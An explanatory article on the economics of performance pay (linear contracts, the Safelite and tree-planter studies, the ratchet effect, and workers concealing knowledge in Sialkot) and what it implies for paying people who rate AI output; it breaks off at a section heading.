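# How Workers Respond to Performance Pay, and What It Means for Paying People Who Rate AI Output

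## The basic model of performance pay and what such pay achieves

Performance pay depends on a recorded result of the work, called the performance measure, such as trees planted, windshields fitted or loans sold. Economists treat it as a problem between a principal, who pays for the work, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The principal wants effort and care, but both are a burden to the agent. An agent on a flat wage gains little by working harder, so principals often tie pay to a performance measure. That measure may not match what the principal values.

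The same problem now arises at AI companies, which pay people, known as raters, to judge, compare, correct or write the outputs that train and test AI systems. How a company pays its raters can change what they report, and their reports shape the system. Most good measurements of how workers respond to performance pay come from older trades, where output is easy to count.

### Four ways to pay for results

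A piece rate is a fixed payment for each unit produced, such as 18 cents for each tree planted. A bonus is paid on top of salary and depends on results. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) reproduces survey figures in which the median salesperson outside pharmaceuticals had a salary of $44,000 and a bonus of $30,000, while the median bonus for nurses and social workers was less than 2% of their pay.

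In a tournament, the employer sets the prizes in advance and awards them by rank, as with a promotion. General Electric paid Jeffrey Immelt $1 million as a vice president and $2.75 million in base pay in his first year as chief executive, though his skills had not grown in proportion. According to Lazear and Shaw, the large salary at the top mainly motivates the people below, who work harder to win it. They say its size is limited because the firm must also compensate people for very long hours and an unpleasant workplace.

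Pay can also depend on a supervisor's judgement. Many Wall Street firms, for example, base year-end bonuses on a largely subjective view of what each person contributed. Lazear and Oyer (2007) point out in *Personnel Economics* that no court can check the supervisor's opinion, so shareholders would gain in the short run by announcing that nobody had earned a bonus. Employees therefore work for the bonus only if they trust the firm not to do that.

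Dismissal for poor work also links pay to performance, but economists usually treat it separately from performance pay. As Bender et al. put it, performance-related pay typically means that the wage varies while the risk of losing the job stays small.

A firm's choice of pay scheme depends heavily on the cost of measuring output. Lazear and Shaw compare hedge fund traders, whose results can be measured quickly, with commercial loan officers. A bank can count the loans an officer sells this month, but any defaults may come years later. Paying per loan may therefore lead to more defaults, and the bank may do better to pay a salary.

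### Hidden action and hidden information

If a principal could see effort and write it into a contract, it could pay for effort. Two gaps in its knowledge prevent this. The first is hidden action, which is effort or care that the principal cannot observe directly. The planting firm can count 900 trees in the ground at the end of the day, but it cannot tell whether the planter took it easy or worked hard on rocky ground. The second is hidden information, which is something the worker knows and the principal does not, such as how fast the job can be done. A planter who has spent a week on a hillside may know that 1,500 trees a day is comfortable there, while the manager who set the price per tree guessed 1,200.

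Lazear and Oyer describe a theoretical solution to hidden action as selling the firm to the worker, who pays a fixed fee for the job and keeps everything the work brings in. Taxi drivers who rent a cab for a shift and keep the fares work on these terms. Since drivers get the full value of an extra hour, they work the right number of hours. Few jobs are set up this way, and one major reason is risk. The driver bears the whole loss from a slow night, and workers generally mind such losses more than firms do.

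### The linear contract

In the textbook model of this trade-off, output is y = e + noise, where e is effort and the noise (weather, hard ground, an awkward car) averages zero and has variance σ². One unit of output is worth 1 to the principal. Pay is w = s + b·y, where s is a salary and b is the bonus per unit of output. A pure salary has b = 0, and the taxi driver has b = 1 with a negative s. Exerting effort e is as bad for the worker as losing c·e²/2 in pay, so each further unit of effort is worse for the worker than the last.

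The worker also dislikes risk, to a degree r. Under the usual assumptions (normally distributed noise and a constant r) uncertain pay is worth its average less r·b²·σ²/2. The worker's net benefit is therefore

s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2.

Only the two middle terms contain effort. One more unit of effort earns b and costs c·e, so the worker stops where the two are equal, at

e = b/c.

The salary has no effect on effort in this model. It only decides whether the worker takes the job.

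Now the principal's side. To keep the worker, the salary has to make up for the cost of effort and the cost of risk, so the principal ends up paying for both. It does best by choosing the b that makes output less these two costs as large as possible. With e = b/c, that quantity is

b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2.

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ² = 0, and so

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

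If c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, then r·c·σ² = 1 and the best bonus rate is 0.5. At that rate, the worker keeps half of each extra unit.

| Bonus rate b | Effort and average output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With these numbers, paying the worker the full value of output does no better than paying a flat salary, because the worker's exposure to luck cancels the whole gain from extra effort. If the principal could see effort perfectly (σ² = 0), the best b would rise to 1 and the net gain to 0.5. If the noise grew to σ² = 2, the best b would drop to 0.2.

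The model predicts that stronger incentives bring more effort and that noisier jobs should have weaker incentives. Lazear and Oyer find ample evidence for the effect on effort. The evidence on noise is, in their words, "decidedly mixed", probably in part because jobs that differ in risk also differ in many other ways.

The table unrealistically shows workers on a flat salary producing nothing. In practice, an employer can set a minimum output and dismiss people who fall below it. The best-known field study of piece rates starts from this situation.

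### Windshield installers at Safelite

Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of automobile glass in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until January 1994. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a business-school case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, reports that the executive John Barlow calculated that installers paid for eight hours spent two and a half hours fitting windshields, at about an hour per windshield, excluding travel. During 1994 and 1995 the company moved them in stages to a piece rate that averaged $20 a unit. It guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings were lower than that in a given week.

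Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, worked out what should happen when a firm switches from an hourly wage to piece rates with guaranteed minimum pay. Under the hourly wage, everyone earns the same amount and has reason to produce only the minimum output. Under the new plan, each worker gets the guarantee or their piece-rate earnings, whichever is larger. The least able workers lose nothing, and average effort cannot fall as long as the firm still enforces its old minimum output. Able workers can now earn more by producing more, so the job attracts and keeps people who would have gone elsewhere. Average output and the spread in output between workers should both rise.

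The company's computers recorded every installation, which gave Lazear 31,104 usable worker-months on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Average output was 2.69 units per eight-hour day under hourly pay and 3.23 under piece rates, and the standard deviation rose from 1.41 to 1.58. These averages don't adjust for the season or the state of the market. With controls for month and year, the regression coefficient on piece-rate pay was 0.36. It fell to 0.20 when Lazear also gave each worker a separate constant, to compare the same person before and after the switch.

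Lazear reads these as gains of 36% and 20%, but they are coefficients on the logarithm of output, so the exact gains are about 43% and 22%. This explains why the published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), reports a 44% rise in output per worker for what looks like the same effect. On either scale, a little over half of the gain came from the same people producing more. Lazear attributes the rest mostly to changes in who worked there.

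The records on departures fit that reading. The switch raised monthly turnover by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the existing rate, but the increase was among less productive installers, and highly productive ones became relatively more likely to stay. The pattern is clearer still for paid sick leave. Average sick hours fell by almost 60%, yet Lazear found virtually no change in the hours a given worker took. The average fell because people who took a lot of sick leave left and the company hired people who took little.

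The gain did not fade as the novelty wore off. In a regression without the separate constants, output rose by 29% at the switch and by a further 26 percentage points over the following year, though sorting probably accounts for some of that growth. A given worker's pay rose by 9.6%, about half as much as that worker's productivity. The company's average labour cost per unit fell from $44.48 to $35.23.

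Piece rates give an installer a reason to hurry, so Safelite penalized faulty work. A badly fitted windshield tends to break soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to buy the replacement glass and redo the job unpaid before taking any paying work. Under another arrangement, the company assigned the unpaid repair at random to someone in the same shop and relied on colleagues to pressure whoever kept causing the extra work.

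The 20% estimate compares workers with themselves, which removes differences in ability, and the staggered introduction helps to separate the effect of the pay plan from company-wide trends. But Safelite's managers chose when each shop switched, rather than assigning the dates at random. If they changed anything else in a shop at the same time, the estimate includes the effect of that change. Lazear calls the figure a pure incentive effect, which is somewhat stronger than the design allows. He is more careful about the general lesson, saying the evidence shows that the choice of pay method matters, not that piece rates are good.

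### Tree planters in British Columbia

A tree-planting company in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree let the economist Bruce Shearer run a randomized experiment on its workers' pay. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer (2004) randomly selected nine of the firm's male planters. He took three blocks of land, each with uniform conditions, and split each block into a part for piece rates and a part for fixed wages. He randomized which planters began under which system, and every planter on a block spent the same number of days under both. The planters did not know they were in an experiment. The firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land, and none of them questioned this explanation.

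In 60 planter-days under each system, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. Weighted across blocks, the gain was just under 20%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The firm checked the quality of planting and found no difference. Since the same nine men worked under both systems, none of the gain comes from sorting. It is very close to Lazear's figure for a given installer, but Shearer warns that the match may be a coincidence, since the task, the technology and the labour market all differ.

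The gain varied a good deal between blocks and between planters. It was 20% on one block, 31% on another and 8% on the last. One planter added 407 trees a day and another added 15. The study covered only nine men over a few weeks, so it can't show what a permanent change would do, or how women or newcomers would have responded.

Shearer also fitted a model much like the linear contract to these data, though with workers who do not mind risk. In the fitted model, the cost of effort rises with effort to the power 2.49, not far from the square in c·e²/2. In the raw data a tree cost the firm about 13% less under piece rates, but the fixed wage in the experiment, $216.70 a day on average, was higher than it needed to be. Shearer used the model to estimate that $200.04 would have drawn the same effort from planters who wanted to keep their jobs. At that wage a tree would have cost 19.1 cents, against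 18.6 cents under piece rates, a difference of only 2.7%.

So the firm saved very little per tree when output rose by a fifth, because it had to pay the planters for their extra effort. Productivity gains are a poor guide to profit in other settings too. Lazear and Shaw cite work by Freeman and Kleiner in which a switch away from piece rates lowered productivity but raised profits, because piece rates had interfered with other aims such as keeping inventories low.

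### What raters do, and how their judgements train an AI system

Raters do three main kinds of work. They compare two or more replies that an AI system has given to the same request and mark the best one, sometimes noting how much better it is and why. They write example answers for the system to imitate. And they grade answers against written criteria, such as whether a medical reply mentions a dangerous drug interaction or whether a piece of code runs. The work ranges from quick choices between two short replies to hours on a single problem in law or mathematics.

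Records of which answer a rater judged better are called preference data. A developer can use them to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until answers that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The AI system then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the system on the comparisons directly.) The raters' habits, good or bad, can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw.

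### Three assumptions that fail in practice

The linear contract assumes that the principal sets the rate b once and does not change it. The planting firm nearly met this assumption, since it fixed a price for each block in advance and paid it. Many employers do change the rate, and a worker who expects high output to lead to a lower one has a reason to produce less.

The model also assumes that the principal wants the same y that it counts. This is nearly true for windshields, because a badly fitted one breaks and the company can send it back to the person who fitted it. It is much less true for ratings. A company can count comparisons per hour as easily as Safelite counted windshields, but careless and careful comparisons look alike in the file, and any harm appears later, in an AI model trained on many people's judgements.

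Finally, in the model, the worker can change y only by working. A tree-planting firm can send inspectors to check the trees, but a rater produces only an entry in the record. If the company doesn't have its own answer to compare, it can't tell from that entry alone whether the rater read both replies or picked one at random.

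## Holding back output when good results bring lower rates

When pieceworkers earn much more than expected, many managers decide that the rate was too generous. They lower it or raise the target that workers must reach before a bonus starts. An AI company does much the same when it shortens the paid time for a task because its raters finish early. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for workers holding back output to prevent such changes.

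### A worked example

Suppose a worker earns $1 for each piece. The effort of making 100 pieces in a period is as bad for the worker as losing $60, and the effort of making 140 is as bad as losing $90. The firm does not know that 140 is possible. If there were only one period, the worker would make 140 pieces and come out $50 ahead, compared with $40 for making 100.

If there is a second period, the firm can cut the rate after counting 140 pieces in the first. It sets the new rate at about 79 cents each, so that 140 pieces earn the worker $110. That leaves the worker $20 ahead in the second period. Slowing down then would not help, because making 100 pieces at the new rate would leave the worker less than $19 ahead.

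| What the worker and the firm do | First period | Second period | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker makes 100 pieces each time, and the rate stays at $1 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Worker makes 140 pieces, and the firm then cuts the rate | $50 | $20 | $70 |
| Worker makes 140 pieces each time under a committed rate of $1 | $50 | $50 | $100 |

A worker who expects the cut therefore makes 100 pieces and hides the fact that 140 are possible. (The table assumes that the job continues, so there is still something to protect in the second period. A worker who knew it was ending would make 140 pieces in the last period, and hiding would then bring $90.)

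The firm loses as well. If each piece is worth $1.50 to the firm, it makes $100 over the two periods when the worker hides and $140 under the committed rate. But it would make $170 if it promised to keep the rate, saw 140 pieces and then cut the rate anyway. A worker who realizes this will not believe a promise alone. The firm needs commitment, meaning a credible promise not to change the pay terms after seeing results.

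Offering more money per piece encourages effort, but it makes the problem worse because the worker has more to lose from a rate cut. At $1.20 per piece, the worker would gain $18 now by making 140 pieces instead of 100, but would lose $40 in the second period if the firm cut the pay for 140 pieces to $110, as before.

Formal models usually have several workers who differ in ability. Cardella and Depew (2016) explain in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that the more able workers in these models match the output of the less able, so the employer cannot tell them apart. The employer then has no evidence for cutting the rate, but it also doesn't get the extra output the more able workers could produce.

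### What observers found on the shop floor

Researchers who worked in factories, or watched others work, described this behaviour decades before economists modelled it. Stanley Mathewson's 1931 book covered non-union workers, so union rules could not explain what he found. He concluded that workers held back mainly because they feared that management would demand more. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) quote one of his workers, who had learned that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

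At about the same time, Western Electric was studying 14 men in the Bank Wiring Observation Room at its Hawthorne plant near Chicago. The men wired, soldered and inspected banks of terminals for telephone exchanges under a group piece-rate plan. They shared an idea of a proper day's work, slowed down once they reached it, and kept their reported output steady from day to day. Asked why, they said that higher output would lead the company to cut the rate or lay people off. None of them had been through a rate cut, and the researchers concluded that the limit had more to do with relations within the group than with money. The ratchet effect could still explain the men's behavior, since workers only have to believe that a cut would follow. The study also took place in 1931 and 1932, when fear of running out of work was reasonable.

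The sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in a machine shop in 1944 and published his account in 1952. The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On jobs with a generous rate, the operators turned in about $1.25 worth of work an hour and then stopped or idled, because they expected anything much higher to bring the time-study staff down to retime the job. One operator told Roy that $1.50 an hour would be enough to make that happen. Roy called this quota restriction. On jobs with a poor rate, where they had little hope of earning much above the guarantee, the operators worked slowly and took the 85 cents, which Roy called goldbricking.

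The ratchet effect is needed to explain only quota restriction. Goldbricking follows largely from the guarantee, because extra pieces add nothing to the pay of someone who cannot beat 85 cents, as was true for Safelite's slowest installers. Goldbricking could also serve as an argument for a better rate. Roy estimated that the two habits together kept the shop at about half its potential output. The figure is rough, since he was one operator judging what everyone around him could have done.

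Some later researchers objected to the word "restriction" itself. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic studies of work, describes how Tom Lupton criticized earlier research for treating management's goals as beyond question. Lupton had a point, since the worker in the example who makes 100 pieces delivers 100 good pieces at the agreed price. Output is still lost, but the firm's inability to make a believable promise not to cut the rate is as much a cause as the worker's concealment.

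### How co-workers enforce a limit

Managers often set one rate for everyone on a job, based on what the whole group produces. This gives each worker a reason to produce more while the others hold back. If ten of the workers from the example share a shop and nine make 100 pieces each, the tenth gains $10 today by making 140. A cut would later cost that worker $20, but one person's output barely changes the group's average. The tenth worker does better by making 140 as long as the extra 40 pieces raise the chance of a cut by less than 50 percentage points. If all ten reason this way, they each make 140 pieces, the firm cuts the rate, and each worker ends up with $70 instead of $80.

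Workers can prevent this by making fast work unpleasant. In the example, anything that bothers a fast worker more than losing $10 is enough. The men in the Bank Wiring room called fast workers names and hit them on the upper arm, a practice they called binging. Cardella and Depew quote Dan Clawson, a historian of piecework, who wrote that enforcing quotas required some workers "to pressure and coerce others".

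Cardella and Depew tested this reasoning in a laboratory at Texas Tech University. Participants did a real task at a piece rate over two work periods. In the baseline condition, the rate was fixed for both periods, which showed how much comparable people could produce when they had no reason to hold back. In the individual condition, anyone who produced too much in the first period got a lower rate in the second. In the group condition, everyone in a group got the lower rate if the group as a whole produced too much. Another condition was the same as the group condition, except that group members could talk before they started.

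Participants clearly held back when they were evaluated individually. When they were evaluated as a group and couldn't talk, they produced about as much as in the baseline, apparently because each left it to the others to hold back. When group members could talk first, they held back again.

So an employer can remove the ratchet effect by judging the group instead of the individual, but only if the workers cannot coordinate. Most of the workers that Mathewson and Roy described saw each other every day. The laboratory groups had only a short conversation, no history together and no way to punish anyone afterwards, so an established crew can probably coordinate better than they did.

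The experiment also showed that people who held back in the first period were less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. The two-period example leaves out this effect. Even if an employer later wins its workers' trust, they may be unable to produce as much as they could have if they had not held back earlier.

### Tree planters without a committed rate

Planting firms in British Columbia usually avoid the ratchet effect by fixing each block's rate in advance. For *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) persuaded one such firm to drop this practice on two blocks in June 2010, and compared the results with those from matched blocks where the firm fixed the rate as usual.

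The manager had chosen each pair of blocks because the planting conditions were the same. But he told the planters on the experimental blocks that he had not had time to look at the ground properly. He said he thought it was similar to the matched block, so they would start at the same 16 cents a tree. If their average output in the first two or three days was lower than on the matched block, he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

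Here slow work brings a higher rate, whereas in the worked example fast work brought a lower one, but the reason for holding back is the same. One crew expected to spend about a week on its block and the other ten days, so the second crew would benefit from any increase for longer. The firm did raise the rate to 20 cents on both blocks.

| Average trees per planter per day | Short block (15 planters) | Long block (8 planters) |
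|---|---|---|
| Matched block, committed rate of 16 cents | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| Trial days, 16 cents but open to revision | 1,566 | 1,246 |
| Later days, 20 cents | 1,910 | 1,650 |
| Estimated fall during the trial, adjusted for weather | 266 | 572 |

Output was 19% lower without commitment, with both blocks combined and the weather taken into account. Bellemare and Shearer put the fall at about 15% on the short block and 39.6% on the long one. The 39.6% is too high because it divides the fall of 572 trees by the constant in their regression, 1,443, instead of the planters' average on the matched block, 1,821. Dividing by that average gives a fall of about 31%, close to the 30% in their introduction.

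The evidence for a fall on the short block is fairly weak. The unadjusted fall of 101 trees is not statistically significant. The larger estimate depends on adjusting for two temperature readings and rainfall with only eight working days of data. The fall on the long block, however, is too large for the weather to explain easily.

At the long block's averages, planters would have earned more by holding back. Over the ten days they expected to be there, each would have earned about $3,060 from three trial days and seven days at 20 cents, including the back pay, compared with about $2,910 from ten days at the committed rate. They would have earned 5% more while planting 16% fewer trees.

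The fifteen planters on the short block planted close to their usual number on the first trial day and far fewer on the second. Bellemare and Shearer think the crew agreed on a slower pace between the two days. The eight planters on the long block slowed sharply from the first day, perhaps because a smaller crew can coordinate more easily, or because they had more to gain.

Output on the long block stayed below its earlier level even after the raise, possibly because a sudden return to 1,800 trees a day would have revealed that the planters had been holding back. They may also have had a target income and slowed down once they reached it, or given up some of the extra earnings for an easier day.

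The difference between the two blocks bears on another remedy, moving workers around. In the worked example, hiding costs the worker $10 now and protects $20 later, so it is worthwhile only if the worker has a better than even chance of still being on the job when the new rate arrives. A firm that moves people before then can learn from one worker's output and apply the new rate to someone else. Bellemare and Shearer read the smaller fall on the short block as support for rotation. But the blocks also had different crews of different sizes, and nobody was rotated partway through a block, so the results fit the theory without testing rotation itself.

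Shearer later ran the opposite version. According to Bojilov and colleagues, the firm started planters above the usual rate and warned them that the rate would come down if they earned too much in the first few days. The planters cut their output by about 20%. Once the firm had lowered the rate, holding back could no longer prevent the cut. Amouzou Agbe and Shearer (2022), in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases*, add that the planters then stopped holding back, although the new rate was still higher than normal.

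Workers also produce less once the piece rate falls below its normal level. In a separate experiment with 37 planters, Amouzou Agbe and Shearer tested both higher and lower piece rates, adding a daily base wage to the lower ones so that planters would accept them. After adjusting for the base wage, they estimate that a 10% cut in the piece rate lowers output by about 7%, while a 10% rise increases it by only about 2.5%. Resentment could explain the difference, but so could extra effort becoming harder steeply enough as planters work more. Either way, an employer that keeps cutting rates loses output both when workers hold back to prevent a cut and when they respond to one.

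### Sales goals in Chile

The planting experiments lasted days. Bojilov and colleagues followed a permanent change at CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile, with a sales force of about 600. Roughly 65% of a salesperson's pay depended on performance, and most of that depended on sales as a share of a monthly goal. In about half of the company, supervisors set the goals as they saw fit. Some raised them sharply after a good month and others hardly did. In August 2016 the company moved these salespeople into its central sales division, which used a published formula:

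goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

The four weights add up to 1, so every extra case of beer sold today raises later goals by a total of one case within a year. Someone who permanently sells 20% more will, after a year, have goals that are 20% higher and be back at 100% of goal. The formula still ratchets, but it was a relief for people whose supervisors had raised goals even more sharply after good months.

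This let the researchers compare salespeople for whom ratcheting fell with those for whom it rose. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, increased sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. An employer that reduces ratcheting without ending it may therefore gain less than it hopes. The researchers estimate that removing ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34 to 39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no firm can credibly promise to ignore past sales forever.

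Daily records from after the change show salespeople slowing down as they neared the month's goal. Compared with days when they had sold less than 80% of the goal, daily sales were 8.3% lower between 80% and 90%, 18.1% lower just after they reached it, and 27% lower above 120%. The commission stopped growing at 125% of the goal, which explains part of the drop above 120% but not why people slowed down before reaching 100%. In a 2017 union document, one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals," and salespeople described the goals as a brake on sales.

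The reorganization also changed other things, and the company did not randomly choose which salespeople it affected. Bojilov and colleagues therefore checked their result against salespeople who had been under the formula all along, and used survey answers to control for other changes. Such checks matter because the usual tests on company data can detect a ratchet effect where none exists, as Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) show with a model in *The Ratchet Effect*.

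The CCU study also gives an example of a believable commitment. The company wrote the formula into the salespeople's contracts, and another division had already used the same contracts for years. A verbal promise not to cut a piece rate is much easier to evade. As Cardella and Depew note, an employer can keep the promise for the old job but reclassify the work as a new job, or hire new workers at a lower rate.

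### When competition between employers helps

A worker who can leave for another employer should have less to fear from a cut in rates. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested this in the laboratory in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*. Participants played either firms or workers, and the firms could not see whether a worker had high or low ability. Each worker chose high or low output, and the firm then chose a high or low fee to charge the worker in the next period. When each worker was tied to one firm, many high-ability workers chose low output to avoid the high fee. This behaviour nearly disappeared when participants could compete for partners, whether conditions favoured the workers or the firms.

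Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*. They argue that workers will inevitably restrict output under competition, and treat cotton spinning and the American welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric as exceptions.

The two results are compatible if the workers are hiding different things. In the laboratory, they hid their own ability. An able worker who reveals it becomes valuable to every firm in the market, so a firm that raises the fee will lose that worker to a rival. In a factory, workers are often hiding that the job is easier than the firm thinks, or that someone has found a quicker way to do it. Once this is known, it applies to anyone who does the job, so in the worked example the firm could hire someone new to make 140 pieces for $110. Rival employers have no reason to offer the original worker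 more, and a firm that keeps paying $140 will have higher costs than its competitors, so competition pushes it towards cutting the rate.

In *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, MacLeod and Kanemoto (1992) show that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible when the firm cannot observe workers' ability. Robert Gibbons had earlier proved that every piece-rate contract is inefficient when the firm cannot observe how difficult the job is. MacLeod and Kanemoto suggest that the two results together may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less popular in manufacturing.

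The tree planters fit this explanation well. They were free to leave, and planting companies in British Columbia bid against each other for contracts, yet the planters still held back a good deal. They were hiding how easy the ground was, which no other employer would pay them for. CCU fits for a different reason. It dominates its market, so its salespeople had few similar employers to turn to. These are individual cases, though, and none is a test in which only the amount of competition varied.

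Commitments on piece rates help explain both exceptions. Lincoln Electric is known for its policy of not cutting a piece rate, however much its workers earn, unless the production method changes. In English cotton spinning, mill owners and unions agreed on published lists of piece rates, which a single mill could not easily undercut. Competition could still put pressure on these employers to cut rates, but doing so meant openly breaking an agreement.

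### Workers who did not slow down

In all of these accounts, workers notice that good results now will make their job worse later. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) found in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* that most people in one large workforce apparently did not notice this.

The researchers worked with a firm whose employees collected customers' orders in a warehouse. The firm paid a bonus based on each worker's speed compared with a target rate. For 1,294 new employees, it decided at random whether a worker's own speed would affect their later targets. If it did, the worker had a reason to slow down, because working faster would make later targets harder to meet. The researchers' model, which allowed for fear of dismissal and for some people liking to work hard, predicted that fully rational workers in this group would reduce their effort by at least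 5.5%. The actual reduction was 0.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. These employees did care about money, since effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm moved from hourly pay alone to a bonus with fixed targets.

A second experiment with 1,447 workers ran for ten months and gave them more opportunity to learn from one another. Effort fell by 1.0%. The response seemed to grow slightly over time, but the increase was not statistically significant.

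To find out why, Abeler and colleagues gave warehouse workers an online task with the same kind of pay scheme. When asked to describe the best strategy, only 19% mentioned the effect on future pay. That rose to 44% in a version that explained the consequences more simply, and participants slowed down by close to the amount the model predicted. People who scored higher on a short test of looking past a puzzle's obvious answer were more likely to notice the effect. Workers who noticed it online also slowed down more in the warehouse. The version published in 2025 keeps the main conclusion that workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would.

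According to the researchers, this oversight is good for the firm and can also be good for the workers, because if everyone understood the scheme, it would produce less for them to share. That depends on how the firm sets pay in response, and individual workers still lost by misjudging their own incentives.

The warehouse result probably differs from those of the other field studies because the link between output and later pay was harder for workers to see. The planters' manager told them that low output would raise the rate, and they would know the outcome within three days. CCU's salespeople had years to learn how their supervisors set goals, and Bojilov and colleagues found that those with less education responded just as strongly as the rest. The warehouse employees were newly hired, and their speed affected later bonuses through a target rate that also changed for other reasons.

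## Hiding what workers know from the employer

Workers can also hide what they know about a job without producing any less. A machinist who finds a quicker way to drill a part may tell nobody for fear of a rate cut, and an expert may hold back knowledge that could train an AI system to do the expert's job. Workers can also lie, for example by telling a manager who asks about a new tool that it is useless when it works well. Or they can tell a supervisor what the supervisor already believes, which may be true but teaches the supervisor nothing.

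A believable promise never to cut the piece rate could persuade the machinist to share what he knows. But it would not persuade workers to be honest about a tool that lowers their earnings at the existing rate. The best evidence on false reports comes from a case involving such a tool.

### A new cutting die in Sialkot

Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Most of the balls have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. A cutter stamps these out of sheets of rexine, an artificial leather, by placing a metal die on the sheet by hand and bringing a hydraulic press down on it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so an experienced cutter wastes only about 8% of a sheet, but pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters were wasting 20 to 24%.

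Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, wanted to study how a useful technique spreads among these firms, so they needed one that none of the firms used. They offered a consultant $4,125 to invent one, but he failed after several days in Sialkot. Then Eric Verhoogen, one of the researchers, saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory cutting pentagons in an unfamiliar pattern. He and the architect Annalisa Guzzini designed a die in which neighbouring pentagons share half an edge instead of a whole one. They later learned that mathematicians had already identified the pattern as the densest known packing of regular pentagons.

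A sheet yielded about 250 pentagons with the old die and about 275 with the new one. This lowered the median firm's rexine cost per pentagon by 6.76%. Pentagons take up about a third of the rexine, and rexine with its cloth backing accounts for a little under half the cost of a ball. The saving therefore came to about 1% of total costs, in an industry with profit margins of only about 8%.

Nearly all the firms paid their cutters by the ball, typically 1.5 rupees, so the owner kept the whole saving when a cutter wasted less rexine. The new die also had to be placed more carefully. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Because the new die cuts more pentagons from each sheet, this is about 16% more time per pentagon. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, as the researchers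 assume, a cutter on an unchanged piece rate would earn about 5% less per hour. But the cutters could not have known this in advance, and if the die had doubled the time per pentagon, they would have earned 25% less per hour.

The owners could easily have made up the difference, because cutters' wages were less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut and the owner paid for all the extra time, the median firm would save about $413 a month and recover the cost of the die and related equipment in 43 days.

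### Fifteen months with few adopters

In May 2012, the researchers gave the die and a half-hour demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave 18 others $300 in cash and the remaining 79 nothing. They expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. By August 2013, only five of the 35 firms and one of the firms that received nothing had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

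Firms that had the die were asked in a spring 2013 survey why they were not using it. Of the 18 that answered, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. Four gave printing problems as their main reason, and five more ranked them second. A new printing screen cost only about $6, so Atkin and colleagues suspect that printers were resisting too. Some printers feared that the new panels would slow them down, but later tests showed no sign of this.

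The one adopter that had received nothing was among the largest firms in the city, and it bought 32 of the dies in nine orders. Unusually, it paid cutters a guaranteed monthly salary plus a performance bonus, partly because an international client wanted every worker to earn at least the minimum wage, so its cutters would lose less pay by slowing down. This fits the idea that piece rates were the obstacle, but it is only one firm, and its size gave it more to gain from the die. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) found no statistically significant link between piece rates and adoption across firms, but they were unlikely to detect one with only six adopters and few firms paying anything other than piece rates.

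### What cutters told owners

The clearest example of a false report comes from a factory visit in the autumn of 2013. The owner told the research team that the new die gave him only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. In the cutting room, his cutter produced 279 pentagons in 2 minutes 32 seconds and said privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked the same question, the cutter said only two to four. The owner told the cutter to cut a sheet in front of him. The cutter got 275 pentagons in 2 minutes 25 seconds, and the firm later adopted the die.

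A cutter at another firm turned down a bonus of about a month's pay for demonstrating the die. He said the owner would not pay him for the extra panels and that the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future". A third owner said he had already solved the problem by paying his cutter an extra 100 rupees a day for the slower work.

In a survey about a year later, 10 of 22 owners said they had discussed adopting the die with their head cutter. All three firms whose cutter recommended the die adopted it, while four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not. Owners may have followed this advice, though some cutters may have honestly thought the die was unsuitable for their firm's orders.

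### Paying cutters to show what the die could do

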